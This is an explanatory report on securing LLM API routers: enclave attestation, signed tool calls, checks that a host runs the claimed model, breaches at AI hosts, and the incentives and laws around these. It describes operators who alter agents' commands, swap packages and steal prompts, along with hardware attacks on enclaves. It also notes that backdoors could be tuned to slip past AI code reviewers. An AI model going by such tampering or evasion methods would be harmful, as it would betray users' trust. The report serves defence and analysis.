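Whoever controls a computer can normally read everything in its memory, including messages that arrived encrypted. An enclave blocks that access, even by the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines).

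Isolation alone doesn't help a remote client, because a dishonest operator could load a malicious program into the enclave. The platform therefore computes a measurement, which is a hash of the image it loaded, so changing even one byte of the program would change the measurement. The hardware puts the measurement in a short document, called an attestation or quote, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker or cloud company.

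In AEGIS, the router design by Xie and colleagues, a small program called the sidecar runs on the user's machine and checks the quote. It opens a connection, sends a random number, and examines the response.

| What the sidecar checks | What the check rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature traces to the platform's root key | A forged quote |
| Debugging is off | An enclave that the operator can look into |
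| The measurement is the expected one | A different program |
| The quote contains the sidecar's random number | An old quote, replayed |
| The quote contains a hash of this connection's certificate | A genuine quote borrowed from another enclave |

Real systems have left out some of these checks. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system whose attestations originally contained no timestamp or random number from the client. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its attestation and connection keys and reused them indefinitely.

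### How AEGIS carries a request

The sidecar sends the request and the customer's router key only after every check has passed. Xie and colleagues contrast this with earlier attested gateways, where the client verifies the gateway after sending the prompt, so any password in the prompt has already leaked if the check fails. Checking a reply only after it is complete can also be too late, because an agent may act on a tool call before the rest arrives. In AEGIS, every piece of the reply travels inside the verified connection, so the operator cannot alter even the early pieces.

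Once the sidecar has released a request, AEGIS handles it in five steps:

1. The enclave decrypts the request and asks the operator's ordinary server for a route. It passes on the customer's router key and a few labels, such as the model's name.
2. The server checks the key, picks a provider account, and answers with the account's key and the name of an approved destination.
3. The enclave looks up that name in its own list of addresses, checks the provider's certificate, and forwards the request body unchanged.
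4. If the provider fails, the enclave asks for another route, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. The reply goes back through the enclave byte for byte, and the server gets the token counts, status and timing.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 use two kinds of call between the enclave and the server, with 18 fields in total. None can hold a network address or any part of the body, so the operator can keep its existing software for accounts, billing and load balancing outside the enclave. The code that carries the messages is 851 lines long.

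### Who checks the 851 lines

An attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. An AEGIS operator publishes the source code, the recipe for building it, and the resulting measurement, then signs all three and records them in a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The customer reviews the source, builds it with the same recipe, and sets the sidecar to accept the published measurement only if it matches their own. The build must be reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same bytes. The log makes it hard for an operator to show one customer a clean version and another a doctored one.

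A check like this would have helped against LiteLLM's malicious but validly signed October release. The malicious image would have had a new measurement, so a sidecar pinned to the old one would have refused to connect. Pinning would also block an urgent security fix until someone had reviewed it.

Most customers won't review code themselves, so Xie and colleagues tried giving the job to coding agents. They planted ten violations of the design's rules in the code and asked two commercial agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. With only ten violations, the exact 95% confidence intervals for the detection rates are wide, at 44% to 97% for the first agent and 69% to 100% for the second. The pilot also didn't model a malicious author's ability to test backdoors on the same agents before publishing and keep a version that got through.

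The agent doing the review needs a trustworthy connection to its model too. If it connects through the router under review, the operator could change its verdict. The measurement also covers more than the 851 lines. The relay runs on a toolkit called nitriding, so a customer who reads only the relay's code is trusting whoever reviewed the toolkit and its libraries.

### What the tests showed

Xie and colleagues tried the four kinds of attack from the study of 428 routers: changed commands, swapped packages, attacks that wait for a trigger, and copied credentials. All four worked on an ordinary router that handled plaintext but failed on AEGIS. They then altered everything the operator controls, such as the destination name in a routing answer. Each change either had no effect on the protected path or made the request fail.

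They also recorded traffic on the operator's machine during a live reply and found only encrypted data. To test whether the relay alters messages, they sent images, tool calls, unusual fields and a very large request through it, and every message body arrived byte-for-byte identical.

These results mainly confirm that the researchers built the boundary they had designed, and they aren't detection rates. An operator who cannot see a command cannot swap a package in it, whenever it tries. The tests don't test the boundary itself, because the threat model assumes that the hardware works and leaves out side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use or other physical traces.

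The relay added about six milliseconds per request, or roughly 0.03% of the 17.8 seconds that models typically took in the sign-c tests. Xie and colleagues measured the delay with a version of the enclave that sent requests to a local stand-in for the provider, so that changes in a real provider's speed would not hide it. That version had a different attestation measurement from the one in the security tests, but real providers answered every request the researchers sent through the secure version.

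AEGIS would work best for a company gateway or a reseller with its own provider accounts. In a chain of four routers, an enclave at the first would protect the messages only as far as the second. Xie and colleagues leave to future work a version in which each enclave checks the next one.

### Can a record show that the router followed its rule?

AEGIS lets the operator choose among the approved destinations and doesn't record why it chose one. Wang and Tian put that choice inside the attested software. The operator signs a service policy, the client states what it will accept in a "request contract", and the software allows only routes that satisfy both. The contract lists fallback hosts separately from hosts that may get the request first, and the software can switch to a fallback only after a type of failure named in the contract. At the end, the software signs a record of the steps it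 took, the usage the provider reported, the agreed prices and the complete reply.

Suppose a customer wants host A and accepts host B only if A is down. A router under this contract could not skip A and send the request to B to earn a commission. But the operator still controls the network outside the enclave, so it could block the connection to A. The record would then accurately show a failure at A followed by a permitted move to B. A contract could require an error message from A itself, which the operator cannot forge, but the operator could still get a genuine one by using up its own rate limit at A.

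Rules that depend on outside data raise a similar problem. OpenRouter now ranks hosts by recent speed, failures and real prices. An enclave could prove that it applied a published formula to a set of numbers, and a customer could repeat the calculation, but this wouldn't prove that the numbers were right. To avoid relying on the operator for them, the software would have to take the measurements itself or get signed ones from someone the operator doesn't control.

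A random routing rule also needs protection against an operator that redraws until it gets the host it wants. Under OpenRouter's old formula, a host charging $3 against rivals at $1 and $2 had about an 8% chance of getting a request first. An operator that could keep redrawing would reach the $3 host after about 12 tries on average, and a record of only the last draw would not show the earlier ones. Wang and Tian describe their record as covering each confirmed execution, so an auditor would also need to know about the abandoned draws.

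In tests of the software path, their prototype added only 0.442 milliseconds of delay at the 95th percentile with one request at a time. Those tests covered less than the AEGIS tests, which ran in a real enclave, so the two delays aren't comparable. The prototype also completed 30 live requests in an Amazon enclave, but each had only one route, so they didn't test the fallback rule.

### Checking the host behind the router

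AEGIS checks that it has reached the right company's server, but it trusts that company to run the right model.

A host can attest its own software. In attested inference, the prompt travels encrypted to a protected machine, and only the measured program inside can decrypt it. The model is far too large to run well on the main processor alone, so the program passes the prompt to a model server on a graphics processor (GPU), which also needs protection. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, written with the security company Pattern Labs, outlines two ways to protect an accelerator such as a GPU. The accelerator can have its own protected mode, as some Nvidia chips do, or the design can connect an accelerator without one to an enclave on the main processor.

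This would address the data policy and the model, which are among the hardest of the six parts of neutrality to check from outside. If the audited program has no code that stores prompts, customers can check the host's promise of zero retention. To prove which model answered, the measurement must also cover the weights, or the program must check their hash when it loads them. Otherwise a host could run the approved server software with a smaller model. A customer can look up the hash of an open-weight model, but only the maker knows the right hash for Claude or GPT.

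An ordinary router might check the host's attestation, but the customer would have to trust that it had. The customer gets the full benefit of the host's enclave only if the router passes along a prompt already encrypted for that enclave.

According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), the hosts Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already use enclaves as a selling point, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

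Other methods check the computation without hiding the prompt. Wu and colleagues describe three of them briefly in their review of earlier work.

| Method | What the host must provide | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The random seed it used to choose each token | A trusted copy of the model |
| SVIP | Some of the model's internal numbers for each answer | A secret test that the right model's numbers will pass |
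| AFTUNE | A trace of the computation, and an enclave | Trust in the enclave, which checks a sample of the trace |

Token-DiFR relies on the fact that a model's random choices can be repeated with the same seed. Suppose the real model gives `lodash` a 60% chance as the next word and `express` 40%, and the seed produces 0.37. That falls within the first 60%, so the model picks `lodash`, and a checker with the same model and seed should get `lodash` too. If a cheaper model had given `lodash` only 30%, the same 0.37 would have selected `express`. Small rounding differences between machines can also change a choice, so it takes a long run of mismatches to give strong evidence of a swapped model. The checker has to run the model again, which takes about as much computing as reading the text through it once, so only the maker can check a closed model.

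SVIP checks which model a host ran without running the whole model again. The host returns internal numbers from the model with the text, and the checker feeds them into a test whose details the host doesn't know. Someone must prepare that test for each model, and the host must change its software to release the numbers.

AFTUNE's cost depends on how much of the trace the enclave checks. If a host falsifies a share *f* of the blocks and the enclave checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching it is

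1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If a tenth of the blocks are false, 30 checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one. A host that ran a different model throughout would get nearly every block wrong, so a few checks would be enough to catch it.

Wu and colleagues point out that SVIP and AFTUNE don't protect an answer from changes on its way back. Even if a host proved that it ran the right model, the next router could still swap a package name in the answer, so the customer would also need a signature or an attested router.

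### What happened at Phala

Phala runs models only in enclaves, according to Miller, so the October break-in there is a useful test of the idea. The affected model was a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its sales page, Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, lists it as "GPU TEE" (a trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave) and offers an attestation report and signed receipts.

According to the technology site Enter.co, Phala reported that an attacker had compromised a server handling OpenRouter's requests for this model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. The attacker obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines. Enter.co doesn't say how the attacker got in or whether those machines were inside the attested boundary. Phala calls its enclaves "confidential virtual machines", which suggests that they were, but this is an inference from the name.

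An attestation could have been valid in either case. The measurement describes the program the machine loaded at startup. It doesn't change if an attacker later gets in through a bug in that program, or reads requests on an ordinary server before they reach the enclave. A customer who checked Phala's attestation during those weeks would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The cause of a break-in at the host NEAR AI is clearer. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models, and was then able to run code on one server. On 8 November the intruder could have seen requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI's code was public and anyone could verify what was running, but the software being verified contained the flaw. NEAR AI writes that confidential computing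 "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

Phala's catalogue shows that it also serves at least one model with SGLang, and the last possible day of its breach was also 8 November. The breaches could share a cause, though nothing published so far establishes one. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, has listed six vulnerabilities in SGLang. One lets a stranger run commands on the server by sending a specially made add-on for the model. An audit of 851 lines is plausible for a relay, but a model server is harder to audit because it is much larger and changes constantly.

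Dragos didn't name the host in its largest case. Attackers stole requests there in late October, as they did at Phala, but that doesn't establish that the host was Phala. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that one attacker seems to have been inside two of the three breached companies at once, because someone used secrets from both on the same rented server. The article doesn't name those two companies either.

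Sources also disagree about which companies OpenRouter removed. Miller, citing a post on X, names Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Enter.co also names Phala, but its other two are Together AI and Novita, and it says Atlas Cloud withdrew its models voluntarily. The three companies Enter.co names are exactly those whose notices OpenRouter links to, so Enter.co may have mistaken a list of notices for a list of removals.

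Miller notes that enclave-based hosts carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so even one of the three removals is more than their share. But attackers target companies, including those with little traffic, so traffic share is a poor guide to how many removals to expect. Three removals are too few to show that enclaves make a host less safe, but they are evidence that an enclave alone is not enough.

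Enclaves might have done better against the other leaks. Enter.co reports that a thief downloaded stored samples of prompts from Together AI after a coding agent exposed a login to the company's code repository. Audited code that stored no prompts would have left the thief nothing to download. Novita sent some requests to MiniMax's own servers from May to November because of a routing mistake, which a fixed list of destinations, like the one in AEGIS, would have blocked.

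A separate incident at Phala in June shows how much security can depend on the parts around the enclave. A flaw in Phala's API let an attacker replace the script that runs before other customers' protected machines start, and the new script copied out their secrets. Phala says the attestation chain was not affected, which is consistent with the rest of this section, but the customers' secrets were still exposed.

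Labels such as "GPU TEE" also cover systems with different levels of checking. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, an outside review of Phala's enclave software, describes a system image built to be reproducible. Phala later made mandatory several checks that it had previously left to each user's policy. Before that change, users who had not written a strict policy could have received a positive result from a weaker check than they expected.

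### Trusting the hardware

All of this depends on the hardware protecting its secrets, and researchers keep finding ways around that protection. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, uses a device attached to a server's memory connections to work out cryptographic keys. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a related attack on Intel and AMD enclaves. Memory encryption hides the contents, but these processors can fail to detect when someone replaces the current encrypted value with an older one.

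Both attacks require access to the machine, which a reseller that keeps its own server has, unlike a cloud company's customers. Other attacks need no added hardware. Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that two attacks let whoever controls the hypervisor read data inside AMD's protected virtual machines. One of them, Mior, also requires control of the server's basic startup software, and it can fake the signed report of what is running. Researchers have demonstrated both in laboratories, and there is no sign of either in the thefts from AI hosts.

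Makers can fix some flaws with updates, so a client should also check that the machine has installed those updates. Trail of Bits describes how WhatsApp's client rejects machines below a minimum patch level. The client reads the level from a certificate that AMD signs, because compromised firmware could report a false level.

The machine's location also matters because physical attacks depend on it, but an attestation doesn't normally include it. Phala (2025) made this point itself after TEE.fail. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a further consequence, found by a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. An attacker can divert a connection so that the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented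 this. AEGIS ties them together with a certificate hash. SC Media doesn't list AEGIS among the affected systems, but AEGIS's proofs assume sound hardware, so they don't cover what happens once an enclave has been compromised.

Some engineers are trying to prove location by other means. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes "Proof of Cloud", in which witnesses vouch that an enclave belongs to a particular cloud company. According to the same article, outsiders can't check the firmware under Google Cloud's enclaves because Google builds it from a private version of the code with in-house tools, and nobody else can reproduce the measurement.

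Some cryptographic methods can compute on data while it stays encrypted, so users don't need to trust a chip. *SoK* (Yaluhin, 2026) counts these among five families of methods for confidential inference, but they need far more computation than an enclave does.

For now, a customer has to trust whoever makes the hardware and holds its root key. A maker that signed a false attestation, or a thief who stole the key, could make any program look like the audited one. AEGIS runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon designs the hardware, owns the building and signs the attestation. The router's operator cannot read messages there if Amazon's system works as described.

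## Why is none of this enforced?

These protections probably go unenforced because the company that would have to add them gains little from doing so, and most customers could not tell whether it had. Speed isn't the obstacle. According to Luo and colleagues, signing a tool call takes a median of 57 microseconds and produces a 373-byte record. An attested router adds about six milliseconds to a request.

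### What each party stands to gain

A provider that signed its tool calls would have to publish keys, replace them periodically, and help customers whose routers broke the signatures. Guan lists the shared work that remains before AEX could become a standard, including an agreed way to find a provider's keys, guidance for gateway makers, test cases in several programming languages, and a public program for checking signatures. Guan regards all of this as engineering work, with no cryptographic questions left to solve.

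Signed replies would mostly benefit people who buy model access through intermediaries, and providers forbid part of that trade. OpenAI's business terms ban customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys. If OpenAI signed its replies, a reseller with forbidden keys could prove to buyers that the answers came from GPT, and OpenAI has no reason to help such resellers. A signature might also hurt a provider in a dispute. If an agent wipes a customer's database today, the provider can point out that someone may have altered the command in transit, and a valid signature would rule that out.

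Providers do lose something under the present arrangement, because a substitute's bad answers damage the reputation of the model it replaced.

Luo and colleagues reported the gap to the maintainers of new-api and to makers of agents, including Anthropic, with a demonstration, a proposed fix and a 90-day deadline. Such a deadline suits a bug that one company can patch, but this fix requires both the provider to sign tool calls and the client to check the signatures. That excuse is weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI, because each makes both a model and a popular coding agent. Anthropic could sign Claude's tool calls and have Claude Code check them, and routers would only need to pass the signature along.

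A router's operator can act without the provider, but it may lose business by being open. A reseller whose low price depends on shared or stolen accounts cannot publish its route. An honest aggregator may also want to keep its routing method secret, and it changes hosts and prices too often to have customers approve new code each time. Yao and colleagues try to address the need for secrecy with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a router prove that it followed the agreed rules without revealing how it ranks models or what text it adds to requests. Wang and Tian try to address the frequent changes by keeping the attested program the same and sending it signed lists of hosts and prices as data.

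Neither design brings in revenue. A router that charges a 5% fee earns $500 on $10,000 of tokens, which has to cover all its costs, including audits. Xie and colleagues suggest that organisations could refuse to use routers that don't attest their code. Until enough of them refuse, an attested router has higher costs than its competitors and looks the same to most buyers.

Those buyers mostly choose based on what they can see. According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which describes the Chinese lab's tests of companies that host its Kimi models, users often choose a host for speed and price and overlook differences in accuracy. Some of the harm also falls on people who didn't choose the router. If a router plants a flaw in a web application, an attacker who exploits it harms the application's users.

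### Making each step pay for itself

*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, starts from these incentives. It argues that detection alone can't solve a structural problem, and that a workable defence has to suit users, routers and providers. It proposes combining existing mechanisms in phases, each designed to benefit its adopters immediately. A proof of concept compatible with LiteLLM kept the router's usual functions and improved users' privacy, with overhead the paper calls acceptable.

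The same principle, applied to the defences described in earlier sections, goes some way to explain which of them are in use.

| Defence | Who has to act | What that party gains before anyone else joins in | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules, sandboxes, keeping secrets out of prompts | Customer | Less damage from a bad command or a leak | Yes |
| Enclave at the host | Host | A selling point for customers with private data | At a few hosts |
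| Enclave at the router | Router's operator | A selling point, but only to customers whose software checks it | A few gateways and some prototypes |
| Signed tool calls | Provider | Very little until clients check the signatures | No |

A working prototype shows that the software can run and roughly what it costs, but not whether the benefits are large enough to make companies adopt it. If the main benefit is privacy for users, for instance, a router's operator still has to find users who will pay for it or switch routers to get it.

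### How companies check each other

Some private enforcement already exists, through contracts and through tests.

| Check | Who checks | How often | What a failure costs | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on selling keys and credits | OpenAI | At its discretion | For credits, loss of the credits or the account | The rule |
| OpenRouter's monitoring of hosts | OpenRouter | Continuously, from real traffic | Less traffic | Speed, uptime and tool-call success for each host |
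| ZDR labels | OpenRouter, mainly from hosts' policies and agreements | Regular canary tests planned since November 2026 | Loss of the label, or removal from the platform | The current list of ZDR endpoints |
| Moonshot's test of hosts | Moonshot, or anyone who reruns it | Periodically | A poor public score | Each host's name and scores |

The resale ban protects OpenAI's control of its accounts but doesn't ensure that resellers deliver honest replies, and a reseller that loses one account can switch to another in its pool. OpenAI's approval process for zero data retention (ZDR) is more useful to customers judging a reseller's claims. OpenAI grants ZDR only to customers it has approved, so a reseller that runs on ordinary accounts can't offer it on OpenAI's models, even if it claims to.

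To join OpenRouter, a host must publish a data policy, sign a confidentiality agreement and answer a security questionnaire. OpenRouter then sends test traffic to measure speed and error handling. It doesn't require ZDR or a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's security controls. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Integration*, each host states its own quantization level. A host loses priority if fewer than 95% of its requests succeed, and is used only as a fallback if fewer than 80% do.

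OpenRouter also tests quality for requests that include tools. It tells hosts that it moves them down the order if their benchmark score is more than one standard deviation below the model's median, though its page for customers gives the limit as two. The comparison needs at least four hosts, and because it measures them against each other, it can miss a fault that most of them share. If six of a model's eight hosts quantized it heavily, the median score would be that of a heavily quantized model.

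ZDR labels have been based mostly on paperwork. OpenRouter takes each endpoint's policy from the host, sometimes negotiates a stricter one, and assumes the worst if the policy is unclear. The setting has also become less strict. Since October 2026, Google has reserved the right to store prompts for up to 90 days if its safety filters flag them. OpenRouter calls this kind of policy "Safety Retention". By default, it excludes endpoints with such policies for enterprise accounts, but a self-serve customer's request marked `zdr: true` can still go to one unless the customer changes a setting. A developer could therefore request zero retention and still have a prompt stored without OpenRouter or the host breaking a promise.

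After the host removals in November, OpenRouter said it would demand "appropriate assurances and validation" before restoring an endpoint's ZDR label. The announcement doesn't define validation or promise to publish test results. Tangle, a smaller service, is stricter about operators in its network that report for themselves which provider they use. Its *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* explains that the gateway leaves these operators out of ZDR routing because it can't verify their reports.

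Even a large customer may have little power to enforce neutrality through its contract. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) warrants that the service will work as its documentation describes. If it doesn't, OpenRouter has to correct the fault, and if it fails to do so within 60 days, the customer can leave and recover prepaid fees for the rest of the term. The agreement allows no other remedy for a breach of that warranty, and a partial refund is poor compensation for a leaked trade secret. OpenRouter also disclaims liability for misrepresentations in model providers' own terms, so if a provider trained on a customer's prompts after promising not to, the customer would probably have to pursue the provider.

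The same agreement prohibits customers from inspecting or analysing the service outside the scope of their licence, and lets OpenRouter terminate immediately if they do. Sending test questions is probably ordinary use, but a company planning a thorough audit would be wise to get written permission.

### Moonshot's public test

Moonshot sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from its own API. One measure is whether the host's copy of the model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one:

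F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP counts the requests on which both the host's copy and the official model call a tool, FP those on which only the host's copy does, and FN those on which only the official model does. Because the model's choices are partly random, even the official API averaged only 76% in repeated runs of Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot therefore accepts anything above 73%.

In November 2025, two of the 11 hosts fell below that line, Novita only just, at 72.2%, and Chutes at 68.1%. The published counts imply that Chutes' copy made about 1,912 of the official model's 1,958 tool calls, plus about 1,745 others. It called a tool on 91% of requests, compared with 49% for the official API, so an agent using it would have acted far more often than the model's maker intended.

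The other measure is the share of tool calls that fit the declared format. For an older Kimi model, four hosts scored between 72% and 73%. SGLang and a similar open-source program, vLLM, scored 73% and 76% in the same test. That pattern looks more like a shared software fault than four separate decisions to cut corners. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer used Moonshot's test, found that the model's tool calling on vLLM was "broken" at first, and set out to debug it. Publishing the scores can therefore improve service without penalties or proof of bad faith.

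Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it has a commercial interest in other hosts looking bad. Outsiders can limit that problem by repeating the test, since Moonshot has published half of the requests and EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* offers a tool that replays the official prompts. But a host could tune its system to the published half. Moonshot also reached many of the hosts through OpenRouter, so a low score could be partly due to the router.

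Moonshot later expanded the test to six checks, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. They cover the model's settings, two kinds of image task, long mathematical answers that reveal damage from quantization, tool calls and coding. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix faults before release. It had found widespread differences between official and third-party services, and feared that users who couldn't tell a flawed model from a badly run one would lose trust in open models.

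That fear gives makers of open-weight models a motive that makers of closed models mostly lack, since OpenAI and Anthropic can tell a dissatisfied customer to buy directly from them. The test covers only part of neutrality, because it doesn't check for swapped packages, stored prompts or inflated bills.

A router without such a test may have to choose between trusting every host and trusting none. In the forum thread *Kimi vendor verifier*, someone who runs the gateway Glama wrote that it had dropped all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". Nobody in the thread confirmed this, but if it is true, honest hosts lost business too.

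### What laws and standards require

Public rules reach this market only at its edges.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it require a test of a router? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | Nearly all businesses in the United States | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, and companies that supply or use AI systems | No, though it requires security measures for high-risk systems |
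| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | No |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and OWASP's list of risks in language-model applications | Nobody, unless a contract adopts them | No; both give general advice on suppliers |

The Federal Trade Commission Act fits best, because it prohibits deceptive practices in any technology. A seller that labels a cheaper model as Claude Opus 5, or advertises zero retention but stores prompts, could violate it. Dragos, whose canaries exposed the breaches at hosts, found a "fundamental disconnect" between how companies market AI services and how they handle the data, according to Cybernews. But the Commission has to show that a particular company deceived its customers, and the evidence is hard to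 get from outside the company, partly because a low test score has several innocent explanations.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with severe risks from the most advanced models. They apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, but not to a company that only forwards requests.

The EU AI Act could affect routers through their customers. It requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to protect those systems against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter their output. The maker of a hiring tool that reached its model through a router would need to consider that risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the router counts as an unauthorised outsider, since the customer chose it and gave it the messages.

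Technical standards could let buyers require proof from a router, but there is no settled format to name in a contract. The signature standards that sign-c and AEX build on, both published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), do not handle tool calls that a router has reformatted. Researchers have proposed several separate replacements, including sign-c, AEX, the signed records of Wang and Tian, and the "route receipts" of *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026). Verik Editorial's *The Proxy That Knew Too Much*, an unsigned commentary on the AEGIS paper of June 2026, noted that procurement rules did not yet mention router attestation.

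### Would a legal requirement help?

A legislature could require routers to attest their code, providers to sign tool calls, or both. The cost would fall most heavily on small routers. If a yearly audit cost $50,000, a router that sold $1 million of tokens a year at a 5% fee would spend all its fee income on the audit, while one that sold $100 million would spend 1%. Customers might end up with a few large routers and less competition on price.

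Cheaper checks could spare small companies much of this. An identity test of GPT-6 Astra costs less than a dollar once someone has prepared the questions, and naming the hosts behind a service costs almost nothing. A legislature could require both from every router and reserve source-code audits for the largest. But small sellers would then get less thorough checks, and Liu and colleagues found most of the tampering among small anonymous sellers.

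A signing requirement might also strengthen the big providers. Sacra's *Provider squeeze threatens OpenRouter*, written for investors, warns that providers could restrict access or raise prices to discourage intermediaries. If clients rejected unsigned replies, a provider could also shut out a router by refusing to sign the replies it sends through that router. To prevent this, the law would have to require providers to sign every reply, including those sent through routers. Attested routers avoid this problem because the provider plays no part in the attestation, but their customers then depend on the hardware's manufacturer.

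Enforcement would be difficult if it relied on outside tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only audits "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends enclaves instead. That criticism is fair for partial substitution but too harsh for complete substitution by a cheaper model, which KBF caught every time. A regulator that fined companies over statistical differences would sometimes punish an honest router for an added prompt.

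The easiest rule to defend would cover claims that companies already make. A router or host that advertised zero data retention (ZDR) or full precision would have to disclose who had tested the claim, when, and with what result. The rule would require no new cryptography, and a company whose claim was untested could comply by saying so.

No such rule would have much effect on an anonymous reseller that already ignores OpenAI's terms. Companies like OpenRouter would comply, but Liu and colleagues didn't test them, so nobody knows how much tampering by them a law would prevent. Agent software is a better way to protect the resellers' customers, because a client that warned about unsigned commands would protect users no matter who sold them access. In email, DKIM signing had been available for well over a decade before Google and Yahoo began requiring it from bulk senders in 2024, and senders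 had to comply if they wanted their messages delivered. Agent makers could do the same only after providers and the main hosts of open-weight models had started signing. Until then, the warning would appear on every command, and users would soon learn to ignore it.
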